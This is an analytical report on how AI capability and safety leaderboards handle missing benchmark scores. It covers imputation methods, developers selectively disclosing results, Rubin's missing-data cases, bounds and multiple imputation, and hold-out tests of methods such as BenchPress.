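Artificial Analysis uses placeholders in only some of its indexes. For its indexes of particular fields, such as law and healthcare, its *Capability Indexes Methodology* states that the company runs every component benchmark itself before combining the scores.

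### Epoch infers a general ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, gives each model one number for general capability without filling in missing scores. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports index values for 264 models. The benchmarks cover areas such as mathematics, coding, science and computer use. A few, such as Cybench, test hacking skill, which is relevant to how dangerous a model could be, but a high score does not show whether the model would refuse to help a criminal.

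The index uses the curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks. A model's expected score depends on its capability, the benchmark's difficulty and how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A missing score adds nothing to the fit.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the curve with two benchmarks of equal difficulty but different steepness:

| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
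|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose one model's only score is 59 percent on WeirdML, and another's is 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Comparing raw averages would put the second model 13 points ahead, but according to the curves, both have an index value of 150.

In practice Epoch would not rate either of them. It requires at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near the ends of the scale are weak evidence of a model's capability. It then fits all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and obtains a range of plausible values for each. Epoch publishes the average of a model's capability range as its index value, with an interval that has a 90 percent probability of containing the model's capability, given Epoch's assumptions. To fix the scale, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so these two models have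 no interval.

Because model values and benchmark difficulties are estimated together, a model's value can change even when nobody has retested it. New results for other models change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, which changes the value of every model tested on it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may publish only their better scores. To counter this, Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards.

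If a model has several scores on a benchmark, for example at different levels of thinking effort, Epoch uses the highest. This makes sense for an index meant to capture the upper end of what a model can do. Doing the same in a safety index would be risky, because the index would describe each model in its safest setting and miss the less safe settings that an attacker would look for.

A single number doesn't show where a model's ability is uneven, so Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It calculates a domain's index only if there are at least two benchmarks in that domain. Epoch explains that a model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general value of 160.

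### Scores inferred from the index

Epoch publishes a chart with a curve for each benchmark, on which a reader can look up the expected score for a model at any index value. Epoch does not present these expected scores as results for named models or include them in a table of scores.

The expected score is also less certain than the curve suggests. In Epoch's model, actual scores vary around the curve with a standard deviation of

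2σ<sub>b</sub> √[μ(1 − μ)],

where μ is the expected score and σ<sub>b</sub> is the standard deviation at an expected score of 50 percent, which differs between benchmarks. Before it sees any data, Epoch assumes that a typical σ<sub>b</sub> is around 0.1. An expected score of 72 percent would then have a standard deviation of 9 points, even if the model's capability were known exactly. The interval around an index value does not include this extra scatter.

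At least one blog post, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, has published inferred results for named models. It estimates time horizons, a capability measure from the testing organisation METR. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes half the time. The post took its data from a chart of Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which includes additional internal benchmarks, and fitted a line between those values and the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The index explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the 50 percent horizon. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which METR had not yet reported on, the post estimated a 50 percent horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 5.5 hours.

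METR then published results for Mythos Preview. The 50 percent horizon was above 16 hours, too long for METR's tasks to measure accurately. The 80 percent horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, little more than half the estimate. A follow-up post, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, points out that METR had tested an early version, but the index value was for the version launched in April. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. This objection is fair, but it also means the estimate for the launched version has not been checked.

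Anthropic soon released new index values, apparently based on 11 evaluations instead of 25. With these values, the same regression gave time horizons of 33.8 and 4.6 hours for the launched version of Mythos Preview. Both estimates fell by about a sixth without any new test of the model's time horizon.

### A safety score that includes estimates

The closest thing to an estimated safety score on a public leaderboard comes from Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. Its Model Trust Scores help businesses choose a model and cover more than safety. For a given business use, each model gets separate scores for capability, safety, speed and affordability, as well as an overall score (Shattuck, 2025, *Which Models Work Best for Your Enterprise AI Use Case*).

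Eisenberg (2025), in *Introducing Credo AI Labs*, describes how the company handles gaps. Credo AI collects results from outside testers on more than 60 benchmarks for more than 30 models. It fills missing values with k-nearest neighbours, the method of averaging over similar models. A language model rates how relevant each benchmark is to a use, from 1 to 5, separately for capability and safety. The weight is then

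weight = ((relevance − 1) / 4)²,

so a benchmark rated 5 has a weight of 1, one rated 3 has a weight of 0.25, and one rated 1 does not count. The safety score is the weighted average of the benchmark scores.

Unlike RankedAGI, Credo AI does not appear to give an imputed value less weight than a measured one. For example, a hypothetical model might have a measured safety result of 0.5 on a benchmark of relevance 3 (weight 0.25) and an imputed result of 0.9 on a benchmark of relevance 5 (weight 1). Its safety score would be (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 1) / 1.25 = 0.82, although its only measured result is 0.5. Readers should be able to notice the problem from a separate confidence score, which is based on how complete and relevant the data are, but anyone who sorts the models by safety would still see 0.82.

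Eisenberg argues that the method works because models with similar designs and training tend to perform alike. In his example, a model does well on GPQA and MATH-500, which test science and mathematics, and the algorithm finds models with similar results and uses their scores to fill in the missing benchmarks. He describes one procedure for the whole dataset and does not treat safety benchmarks separately. The algorithm could therefore estimate a missing safety score from models that resemble the target mainly in science and mathematics. Whether that works depends on how closely safety follows capability, and Eisenberg reports no accuracy test for the safety estimates. He argues that most scores are now missing because independent testers have not reached a model yet, and no longer because developers hide bad results. If developers still hide bad safety results, the estimates will tend to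 be too favourable.

Credo AI presented the scores in September 2025 as an experiment that might change or disappear, so this description covers its method at that time.

### Safety leaderboards run the tests

No dedicated safety leaderboard is known to predict missing scores. The ones that explain their methods run their own tests and rank only the models they have tested.

The Center for AI Safety runs all the capability and risk evaluations on its dashboard itself, including the six tests in its Risk Index, so that models face the same conditions. Capability and risk rankings can differ widely. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the model led the dashboard's text and vision rankings but came ninth on the Risk Index. A leaderboard operator who had estimated its risk scores from its capability scores, assuming that more capable models are safer, would have ranked it far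 too high for safety.

Running the tests does not guarantee a full table, as Alibaba's missing result for Agent Red Teaming shows.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, avoids gaps by keeping its list short. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its leaderboard, which started with four models tested under identical conditions. The score is the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. FAR.AI found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it reports a lower limit instead of an exact cost, estimating that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000. That limit depends on FAR.AI's own attack tools, and a better attacker might need less.

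EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) ranks 17 models using its own tests. It names four criteria: respect for human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of socially harmful actions. The highest-ranked models have only three scores each, so one criterion evidently does not count yet. Their overall scores are the averages of those three. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in first place, has 74, 100 and 68, which average to 81. EuroSafeAI labels the data preliminary, but a reader who sees "81" next to four criteria could easily assume that it covers them all. The same criterion seems to be missing for every leading model, so the omission does not favour one of them over another the way Alibaba's missing test might.

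Kaiyom and colleagues published a complete table for HELM Safety, so there were no missing scores to estimate. The drawback is that a model gets no score until someone pays for and runs the whole suite.

### The Future of Life Institute leaves gaps to its reviewers

The Future of Life Institute rates companies, not models. Seven outside experts assign the grades in its Summer 2026 index. Benchmark results are part of the evidence in one of six areas, Current Harms, where they make up four of the nine indicators. The other five indicators cover protection against harmful fine-tuning, watermarking, privacy, safety incidents and military use.

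The Institute did not estimate scores for Meta's Muse Spark, which lacked all four benchmark results. The reviewers still gave Meta a D− for Current Harms. They use no fixed weights, so each reviewer decides how much a missing benchmark matters. Their written comments on Meta concern child safety and sexual companion chatbots, which suggests that the grade rested largely on incidents. The D− counts toward Meta's overall grade just as it would for a company with full benchmark results. In effect, the reviewers' judgement replaces the missing scores, and nobody outside the panel can see what they assumed about the missing tests.

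In another part of the same area, the Institute does have a fixed rule, though it imputes a fact rather than a score. If a company publishes nothing about whether outsiders can fine-tune its leading models or download their weights, the Institute assumes they can do neither. Fine-tuning can strip out a model's safeguards, so this assumption favors companies that publish nothing. It may well be right in most cases, since a company that releases a model's weights has good reason to announce it.

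The Institute could have filled one of Meta's gaps with an older result. In its previous edition, the Future of Life Institute listed a score of 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies. Carrying that score forward would have placed Meta eighth of nine. Seven other companies have results in both editions, which makes it possible to check how well this shortcut would have worked for them:

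| Company | AIR-Bench, late 2025 | AIR-Bench, mid-2026 | Error if carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Anthropic | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Alibaba | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| xAI | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Z.ai | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.39 |

The average error is 0.17 on a scale of 0 to 1. The old score was close to the new one for the four companies that already scored above 0.7, but badly wrong for the three with low scores. Z.ai went from fifth of the seven to first. Meta's 0.71 lies between the two groups, so the old scores are little help in predicting Muse Spark's score. Seven pairs are a small sample, and each pair consists of different models from the same company, sometimes of different sizes, but the errors still show that the Institute had good reason to leave the cell empty.

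### Reporting the possible range

The AI Pluralism Index also rates organisations, and it has the most explicit rule for missing information. Mushkani designed it in *Measuring What Matters* to measure how much say affected people have in how AI providers build and run their systems. The index has four equally weighted parts: participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability. Each part consists of indicators scored from 0 to 1 using public documents, and many indicators have no evidence either way.

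Mushkani calculates three scores. The known-only score averages the indicators that have evidence. The lower bound counts every unknown indicator as 0, and the upper bound counts every one as 1. If K is the known-only score and C is coverage, the share of indicators with evidence, then within each part

lower bound = C × K

upper bound = C × K + (1 − C).

The two bounds differ by 1 − C, the share of indicators that are unknown. As long as the known indicators are correct, the score that full evidence would produce is certain to fall between the bounds, and this requires no statistical assumptions.

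In the pilot results, OpenAI had a known-only score of 0.32 with about 40 percent coverage, and Anthropic had 0.20 with about 28 percent. If coverage were the same in all four parts, OpenAI's range would run from 0.13 to 0.73, entirely inside Anthropic's range of 0.06 to 0.78. OpenAI leads on the available evidence, but full evidence could reverse the order.

Ranges this wide don't help much in choosing between two providers, so Mushkani recommends different scores for different purposes. For procurement and safety-critical uses, he advises buyers to use the lower bound and set minimums for both score and coverage. A provider can then raise its score by publishing evidence and gains nothing by withholding it. For research, he prefers the known-only score, together with the full range and the coverage.

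The same calculation works for a safety composite, but the cautious value to fill in depends on whether high or low scores are better. On the Risk Index a low score is good, so counting Alibaba's missing test as 0 would assume perfect resistance to attack. Alibaba would then average 46.9 and rank third of eight. Counting the test as 100, the worst possible score, would give Alibaba an average of 63.6 and put it seventh.

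## Why safety scores are missing and how that biases estimates

Every prediction method learns from published scores. If developers tend to publish good safety results and withhold bad ones, estimates of the missing scores will be too favourable, however good the method. The size of this bias depends on how many scores are missing and why.

### How few safety results developers publish

The AI Index chapter by Stanford HAI also lists which results developers reported for seven well-known models on nine capability benchmarks and nine safety and responsible AI benchmarks. The safety group includes BBQ, HarmBench, and tests of factual accuracy, hacking skill and manipulation.

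| Model | Developer | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Safety benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | Mistral | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 0 | 0 |

Coverage is 57 percent for the capability benchmarks (36 of 63 cells) and 8 percent for the safety benchmarks (5 of 63). Only OpenAI reported a result on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks. xAI reported nothing in either group, so an empty safety row doesn't always mean a developer is more secretive about safety than about capability.

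An older survey gives counts for individual benchmarks. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPrompts*, took the 50 highest-ranked entries on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in July 2024, which came from 29 model releases, and read what the developers had published about each release. These were the most popular open safety datasets:

| Dataset | What it tests | Releases with a result (of 29) |
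|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | repeating common human falsehoods | 8 |
| BBQ | social bias in answers to questions | 6 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | responses to varied attacks | 3 |
| ToxiGen | toxic text completions | 3 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | toxic text completions | 3 |

Developers used 14 open safety datasets, six of them only once. A score matrix of the 29 releases and 14 datasets would be about 9 percent filled. Developers gave no quantitative safety results for 13 releases, including GPT-4o, the strongest model at the time. They did report such results for the other 16, but 11 of those reports relied at least partly on undisclosed private data, which outsiders cannot use to test other models.

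Outside testers fill only some of these gaps. Stanford HAI notes that the best-known independent evaluators, such as Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, mostly measure reasoning, coding, mathematics and work with images. Developers have also become less open about their models in general. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates this disclosure, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

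### What developers say about the gaps

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared what developers and outsiders report on seven subjects, including bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, privacy and environmental impact. The study used 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. Bias and sensitive content overlap with what safety benchmarks test, but the study did not cover areas such as biological weapons.

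For each subject, a report got between 0 points (no evaluation) and 3 points (enough detail to understand the result). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of this difference probably arises because the researchers scored every developer's report on all seven subjects, including those it left out, but found outside evaluations by searching for work on each subject.

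Developers differed widely. On sensitive content, Google averaged 2.0, Meta 1.75, Anthropic 1.33, OpenAI 1.29 and Mistral 0.45. Some developers also reported less over time. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit organisations that develop models. Some gave practical reasons for missing evaluations, such as a lack of staff or good tests. Others were concerned about appearances. One said that in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another said that firms leave out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers report least where bad findings could damage their reputation or bring regulatory trouble.

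Ten interviews are a small sample, and they concern whole subjects rather than individual scores. No interviewee describes withholding a particular bad safety score. The interviews do show that developers have a motive to do so, as well as more innocent reasons for not reporting a score. Whether a prediction method can handle missing scores depends on why they are missing.

### Rubin's three cases

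In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases based on that paper. In the table below, Y is all the scores in a matrix, including unobserved ones, and M is the pattern of filled and empty cells.

| Case | What the pattern depends on | Leaderboard example |
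|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | No scores: P(M given Y) = P(M) | An operator can afford to test half the models and draws lots |
| Missing at random | Known scores only: P(M given Y) = P(M given the known part of Y) | An operator runs a safety test only on models that scored above 75 in mathematics, and publishes all the mathematics scores |
| Missing not at random | The missing scores themselves, even after taking the known ones into account | Developers publish a safety result only if it is good |

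If an operator randomly chooses which models to test, the average safety score of the tested models will be less precise than an average over all the models, but not biased.

"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because the gaps can follow a strict rule. Suppose four models score 60, 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics, and would score 70, 75, 80 and 85 on a safety test. The operator tests only the two models with the highest mathematics scores. Their average safety score is 82.5, but the average for all four would be 77.5. A line through the two known points gives 70 and 75 for the untested models, which restores the correct average. The operator's choice depended only on mathematics scores, and the line takes those into account.

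Rubin proved a general version of this. If the data are missing at random, and the parameters that govern the gaps are distinct from those that govern the scores, an analyst using Bayesian or likelihood methods can ignore the process that caused the gaps, but still needs the right model of the scores. In the example, no AI model below 75 in mathematics has a safety score, so the operator has to assume that the line continues below that score. HELM Safety poses a similar problem because it is closed to new evaluations. Release date may explain why newer models lack scores, but the leaderboard has no newer models with which to check whether the old pattern still holds.

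Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders mostly test models from the United States, followed by Chinese ones, probably because these are the most popular. The resulting missing scores count as missing at random only if the analyst has data on popularity and testers don't also choose models because they expect them to behave badly.

The exact definition has confused statisticians. *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) shows that Rubin's condition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while many later authors apply it to every pattern that could have occurred. Suppose developers would withhold any bad score, but every model happens to do well, so the table is full. The data are missing at random by Rubin's definition, because nothing is missing, but not by the stricter one, because a bad score would have been withheld. Seaman and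 colleagues also found that the term "missing completely at random" does not appear in Rubin's 1976 paper, which instead calls the observed data "observed at random".

### Why published scores cannot reveal the bias

When a developer withholds bad results, its scores are missing not at random. The usual check on a prediction method is a hold-out test, hiding known scores and predicting them. Because this test covers only known scores, a method can pass it perfectly even if all its estimates of the withheld scores are badly wrong.

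In this invented example, six models have scores on a capability test and a safety test. Their developers publish only safety scores of 75 or higher.

| Model | Capability score | True safety score | Published? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 80 | yes | – |
| 2 | 70 | 85 | yes | – |
| 3 | 80 | 90 | yes | – |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | no | 80 |
| 5 | 70 | 65 | no | 85 |
| 6 | 80 | 70 | no | 90 |

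The three published scores lie on a line. If a researcher hides any one of them and predicts it from the line through the other two, the hold-out error is zero. The same line gives estimates of 80, 85 and 90 for the other three models, and each is 20 points too high.

The researcher can hide only published scores, so the test doesn't show how well the method predicts withheld scores, which follow a different pattern. Among models with a capability score of 70, the published safety score is 85 and the withheld one is 65, but the public data contain only the 85. Neither more published scores of the same kind nor a more sophisticated method would fix this.

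The effect on the average score is simple to calculate:

bias = share withheld × (average of published scores − average of withheld scores)

Suppose developers withhold half the scores, and the published scores average 85 while the withheld ones average 65. The published average is then 0.5 × 20 = 10 points too high. On a real leaderboard, the bias would be smaller if developers also published some bad results or if many scores were missing for reasons unrelated to how the models scored. Calculating the bias requires the average of the withheld scores, which the public does not have. The most direct way to estimate it is to run the benchmark on a random sample of the models whose results are missing.

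### Selective disclosure on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective disclosure comes from Chatbot Arena, a capability leaderboard. Its users see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and the votes are turned into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these comparisons across 243 models. They found that some developers had tested many versions of a model privately and did not have to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images.

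Picking the best of several scores biases the result upward even if the versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck. If the luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of two equally good versions will score about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They also simulated more versions, but the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

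Arena, the leaderboard's operator, disputed much of this. It pointed out that the uncertainty ranges of the two identical entries overlap, so the difference could be due to chance, and that the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose. It calculated that testing 50 versions raises a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks toward zero as new votes come in. Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism, replying that any developer may test several versions and that Cohere had tested more unreleased models than OpenAI or xAI in the first months of 2025.

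Arena nevertheless announced some changes. If a developer tested more than ten versions at once, Arena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. It also planned to mark retired models and to state explicitly that all developers may test multiple versions. Earlier in April 2025, it had promised to update its policies after a dispute over Llama 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters.

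The two sides agree that developers can see scores that the public never sees. They disagree about how much this distorts the ranking, and Arena's objection to the simulation is fair. But Arena's main defence, that new votes correct a lucky score, doesn't apply to safety benchmarks with a fixed set of questions. If a developer runs such a benchmark on several versions or settings and publishes the best result, that result stays in the table until somebody repeats the test.

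### What a developer gains by withholding a score

A developer can also choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose model P scores 90, 80 and 40 on three safety tests, and model Q scores 80, 80 and 70. P's average is 70 and Q's is 76.7, so Q ranks higher. If P's developer withholds the 40 and the leaderboard averages whatever is available, P's average rises to 85 and P ranks above Q. Under this rule, a developer gains by withholding any score below the average of the model's other scores.

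Imputation reduces the reward for withholding a score but does not remove it. If the operator estimates P's missing score as 70, P's average is 80, which still beats Q. A developer now gains whenever the estimate is higher than the real result. The developer may not know the estimate in advance, but if a score is unusually bad for an otherwise good model, a method based on similar models would very likely predict a higher one.

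The ranking method that Himmi and colleagues developed for language-processing benchmarks has the same weakness. It uses ranks instead of scores. If a benchmark has results for only two of three systems, the method includes every complete ranking that keeps those two in order, with the untested system first, second or third. It weights these three rankings equally, so the untested system beats the better of the other two in one third of them and the worse one in two thirds. The method then adds up these shares over all benchmarks and ranks the systems by their totals, a procedure known as a Borda count.

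Himmi and colleagues tested the method by deleting scores at random from real benchmark tables. When they deleted between 5 and 40 percent, the method's ranking stayed closer to the original than the ranking from simple averaging did. Depending on the dataset, the two methods agreed on the best system in only 10 to 52 percent of cases. But random deletion makes scores missing completely at random, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when developers withhold bad results. The method places an untested system in the middle of a benchmark's ranking on average, so any developer whose model would finish in the bottom half gains by not reporting its score.

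Lower and upper bounds like Mushkani's hold whatever the developer's motives for leaving out a score. P's two known scores add up to 170, so its average would be 170 / 3 = 56.7 if the third score were 0 and 270 / 3 = 90 if it were 100. Q's average of 76.7 is between these bounds, so we can't tell from the published scores which model is safer. P has the higher average only if its missing score is above 60.

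Most models have so few published scores that the bounds are very wide. For an equally weighted average of the nine safety benchmarks in Stanford HAI's table, each on a scale of 0 to 100, the bounds would be 67 points apart for Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic reported three results, and 89 points apart for GPT-5.2, for which OpenAI reported one.

An operator could narrow P's range by assuming that its missing score is no worse than the lowest published score on that test. If the lowest published score were 30, P's lower bound would rise to 66.7. But if developers withhold bad results, the lowest published score is too high to use as a minimum for the missing one.

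Mushkani advises ranking models by their lower bounds for safety-critical uses, which would remove the incentive to withhold scores. BenchLM used to fill gaps with conservative values, which weakened that incentive.

### Why one estimate per gap hides uncertainty

Designers of country rankings faced missing data long before AI leaderboards existed. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), is a technical guide to indices that compare countries in areas such as competitiveness and sustainable development. The JRC's *Step 3*, a set of training slides from 2019, distinguishes gaps in a single column, entirely empty rows, and gaps scattered across the table. An analyst can easily see these patterns but can't tell from them whether the missing values were good or bad.

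The simplest treatment, single imputation, fills each gap with one value and then treats the table as complete. Even if the values are right on average, this makes the results look too certain. Suppose four models score 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a benchmark, and an analyst gives four untested models the average, 75. The standard deviation falls from 12.9 to 8.5 because the new values add no spread. The standard error, which measures how far the average might be from the true average, falls from 6.5 to 3.0, so the average looks more than twice as precise even though nobody has tested another model.

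Predicting a separate value for each model is better than giving every model the same one, but the predictions still lie exactly on the fitted pattern, while real scores scatter around it. Correlations calculated from the completed table are therefore often too strong. Anyone who uses that table to justify further predictions is partly treating the method's assumptions as evidence.

Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with different plausible values. The values vary as much as real scores vary around the prediction, and they also reflect uncertainty about the fitted model. The analyst calculates the result separately for each completed table, then averages the results. Their total variance is

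T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B,

where m is the number of completed tables, W is the average ordinary variance within each table, and B is the variance of the results between tables. The factor 1 + 1/m allows for the limited number of tables.

For model P, suppose the operator's method predicts a third score of 70, give or take, and produces five plausible values:

| Plausible third score | P's average | Ahead of Q (76.7)? |
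|---|---|---|
| 45 | 71.7 | no |
| 65 | 78.3 | yes |
| 70 | 80.0 | yes |
| 80 | 83.3 | yes |
| 90 | 86.7 | yes |

The combined estimate of P's average is 80, the same as with a single value of 70. The variance between the five results is 31.9. If ordinary measurement error gives each average a standard error of 2, W is 4 and T is 4 + 1.2 × 31.9 = 42.3. The standard error of P's average is the square root of T, or 6.5, whereas single imputation would give 2. P's lead over Q is also uncertain, since it disappears in one of the table's five cases. A real application would use many more than five values.

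Multiple imputation cannot correct a prediction that is wrong because developers withheld bad scores. P's real score was 40, lower than all five plausible values, because the method learned from published results. Drawing a thousand values instead of five would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong range. P's true average of 70 is still within two standard errors of the estimate, so the result is not absurd for this one model. But if many developers withhold their worst scores, nearly all the errors will be in the same direction, and averaging over many models will not cancel them out.

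An analyst can at least check how far withheld scores would have to fall below their predicted values to change a ranking, by lowering all the imputed values by the same amount and recalculating. Lowering them by 10 points brings P's average down to Q's, so P's lead depends on the assumption that withheld scores are less than 10 points worse than predicted. In the example with six models, they were 20 points worse. The analyst cannot tell from the published scores which figure is closer to the truth for a real benchmark, and so has to justify the assumption with other evidence, such as independent tests of models whose developers had published nothing.

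## Tests that hide known scores and predict them back

A hold-out test shows how well a method recovers published scores, but no test on published data can reveal the bias from withheld results. Nearly all the hold-out tests below use capability benchmarks, so their error figures do not apply to safety scores.

### BenchPress's main result

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress in the most detail. In their matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, 2,604 of the 11,172 cells (23.3 percent) hold a known score. For each model, they hid a random half of its known scores and predicted them from the remaining half and the other models' scores. They repeated this with different random halves, making about 20,000 predictions per method.

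BenchPress's median absolute error was 4.6 points, so half of its predictions missed by less than that and half by more. These are the results for BenchPress and some alternatives:

| Method | Median error in points | Median error as a share of the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the benchmark's average | 10.0 | 15.6% |
| Regression on related benchmarks | 4.7 | 7.8% |
| BenchPress | 4.6 | 7.8% |
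| GPT-5.5 without names | 4.7 | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with names | 3.5 | 5.9% |

BenchPress's error is less than half that of a guess that ignores which model is being scored. Regression is about as accurate, but it could not predict 16 percent of the hidden scores because too few models had scores on both benchmarks. GPT-5.5 beat BenchPress only when it was given the real names of the models and benchmarks. Without the names, the two were almost equally accurate.

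Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the test on an updated matrix from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, and the median error was 4.4 points. They also built matrices from two public collections, HELM and Every Eval Ever, and the error was 2.9 points on both. Guessing each benchmark's median score would have given an error of 4.1 points on HELM and 7.0 on Every Eval Ever, so BenchPress cut the error by 30 percent on HELM and 59 percent on Every Eval Ever.

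The comparison with a simple guess matters even more when most models score within a narrow range. On HELM Safety, most score between 90 and 98 percent, so a guess of 94 for every model will usually be within four points. A small error on such a benchmark would not show that a method can distinguish safer models from less safe ones.

Some of the error comes from the scores themselves. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs of the same test can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that different test software can shift a score by more than 5 points. They took most scores from developers' own publications and accepted that test conditions varied. BenchPress therefore predicts the score someone would probably report for a model, which may differ from its score in a controlled test.

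### The evidence for two factors

Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe their matrix as "effectively rank-2", meaning two factors capture most of the differences between models. One piece of evidence is the hold-out test mentioned earlier, in which the error was lowest with two factors.

Near-duplicate models could have produced this result, because a method can fill in a model's hidden score by copying its near-duplicate's score. In a check for this, the 17 newest models were removed, and each was predicted individually using the older models' scores and two thirds of its own. Two factors still gave the lowest error on logit-transformed scores, the kind BenchPress uses. On raw scores, one, two and three factors did about equally well.

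They also looked for parts of the matrix with no missing scores and calculated how much of each part's variation one or two factors explain. The last column below shows the least variation that two factors could explain in a table of that size, whatever the scores.

| Benchmarks | Models | Explained by one factor | Explained by two | Minimum for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 50% |
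| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 29% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 33% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 40% |

The minimum is high because the tables are small. Once each benchmark's average is subtracted, six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so the two largest always account for at least two fifths of the variation. The actual figures are far above this minimum, so the pattern is real. But a complete table can include only benchmarks that many developers report, and developers report few safety results.

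Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* supports the general finding with different data. Across 17 benchmarks, the median Spearman correlation between pairs was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

The main factor, general capability, ranks models much as their average scores do, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89. A benchmark's loading measures how strongly it is related to this factor. The loadings run from 0.042 to 0.097, and each would be 0.087 if all the benchmarks were equally related to the factor. The five lowest loadings include those of the column named "Safety" and FACTS Grounding, a test of factual accuracy. The other factor separates benchmarks on long documents and coding from those on web search and competition mathematics.

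Neither factor has an obvious connection to refusing harmful requests or resisting attacks. Together they could explain 95 percent of the variation in a table of capability scores but very little of the variation in a column of safety scores.

### What a median error leaves out

The median error depends only on the middle of the distribution. Suppose one method misses five scores by 1, 2, 4.6, 6 and 8 points, and another misses them by 1, 2, 4.6, 30 and 50. Both have a median error of 4.6, but their average errors are 4.3 and 17.5. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the median because a few large misses would dominate an average. The median suits describing a typical prediction, but a reader who relies on a safety estimate also needs to know about the large misses.

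Their prediction intervals show roughly how large these misses are. The intervals had to be about 27 points wide to contain 90 percent of the hidden scores, and about 35 points wide to contain 95 percent. If estimates on a refusal test had similar errors, a model with an estimate of 85 percent could plausibly refuse anywhere from about 71 to 98 percent of harmful requests. That difference could determine whether a deployer accepts the model.

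The 90 percent figure is also an average over all benchmarks, so the intervals for a few safety benchmarks could be very unreliable without visibly changing it. Suppose 95 percent of the hidden scores came from capability tests and the intervals contained 92 percent of those. The overall figure would still be 90 percent if the intervals missed nearly half of the remaining scores.

BenchPress can identify some of its better predictions in advance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted the predictions by how wrong BenchPress's second, smaller model expected them to be:

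| Predictions kept | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| All | 4.6 |
| Most trusted 60% | 3.1 |
| Most trusted 40% | 2.5 |
| Most trusted 20% | 1.8 |

An operator could publish only the most trusted estimates, but this would probably leave many safety cells empty, because the ranking places scores with plenty of related data higher.

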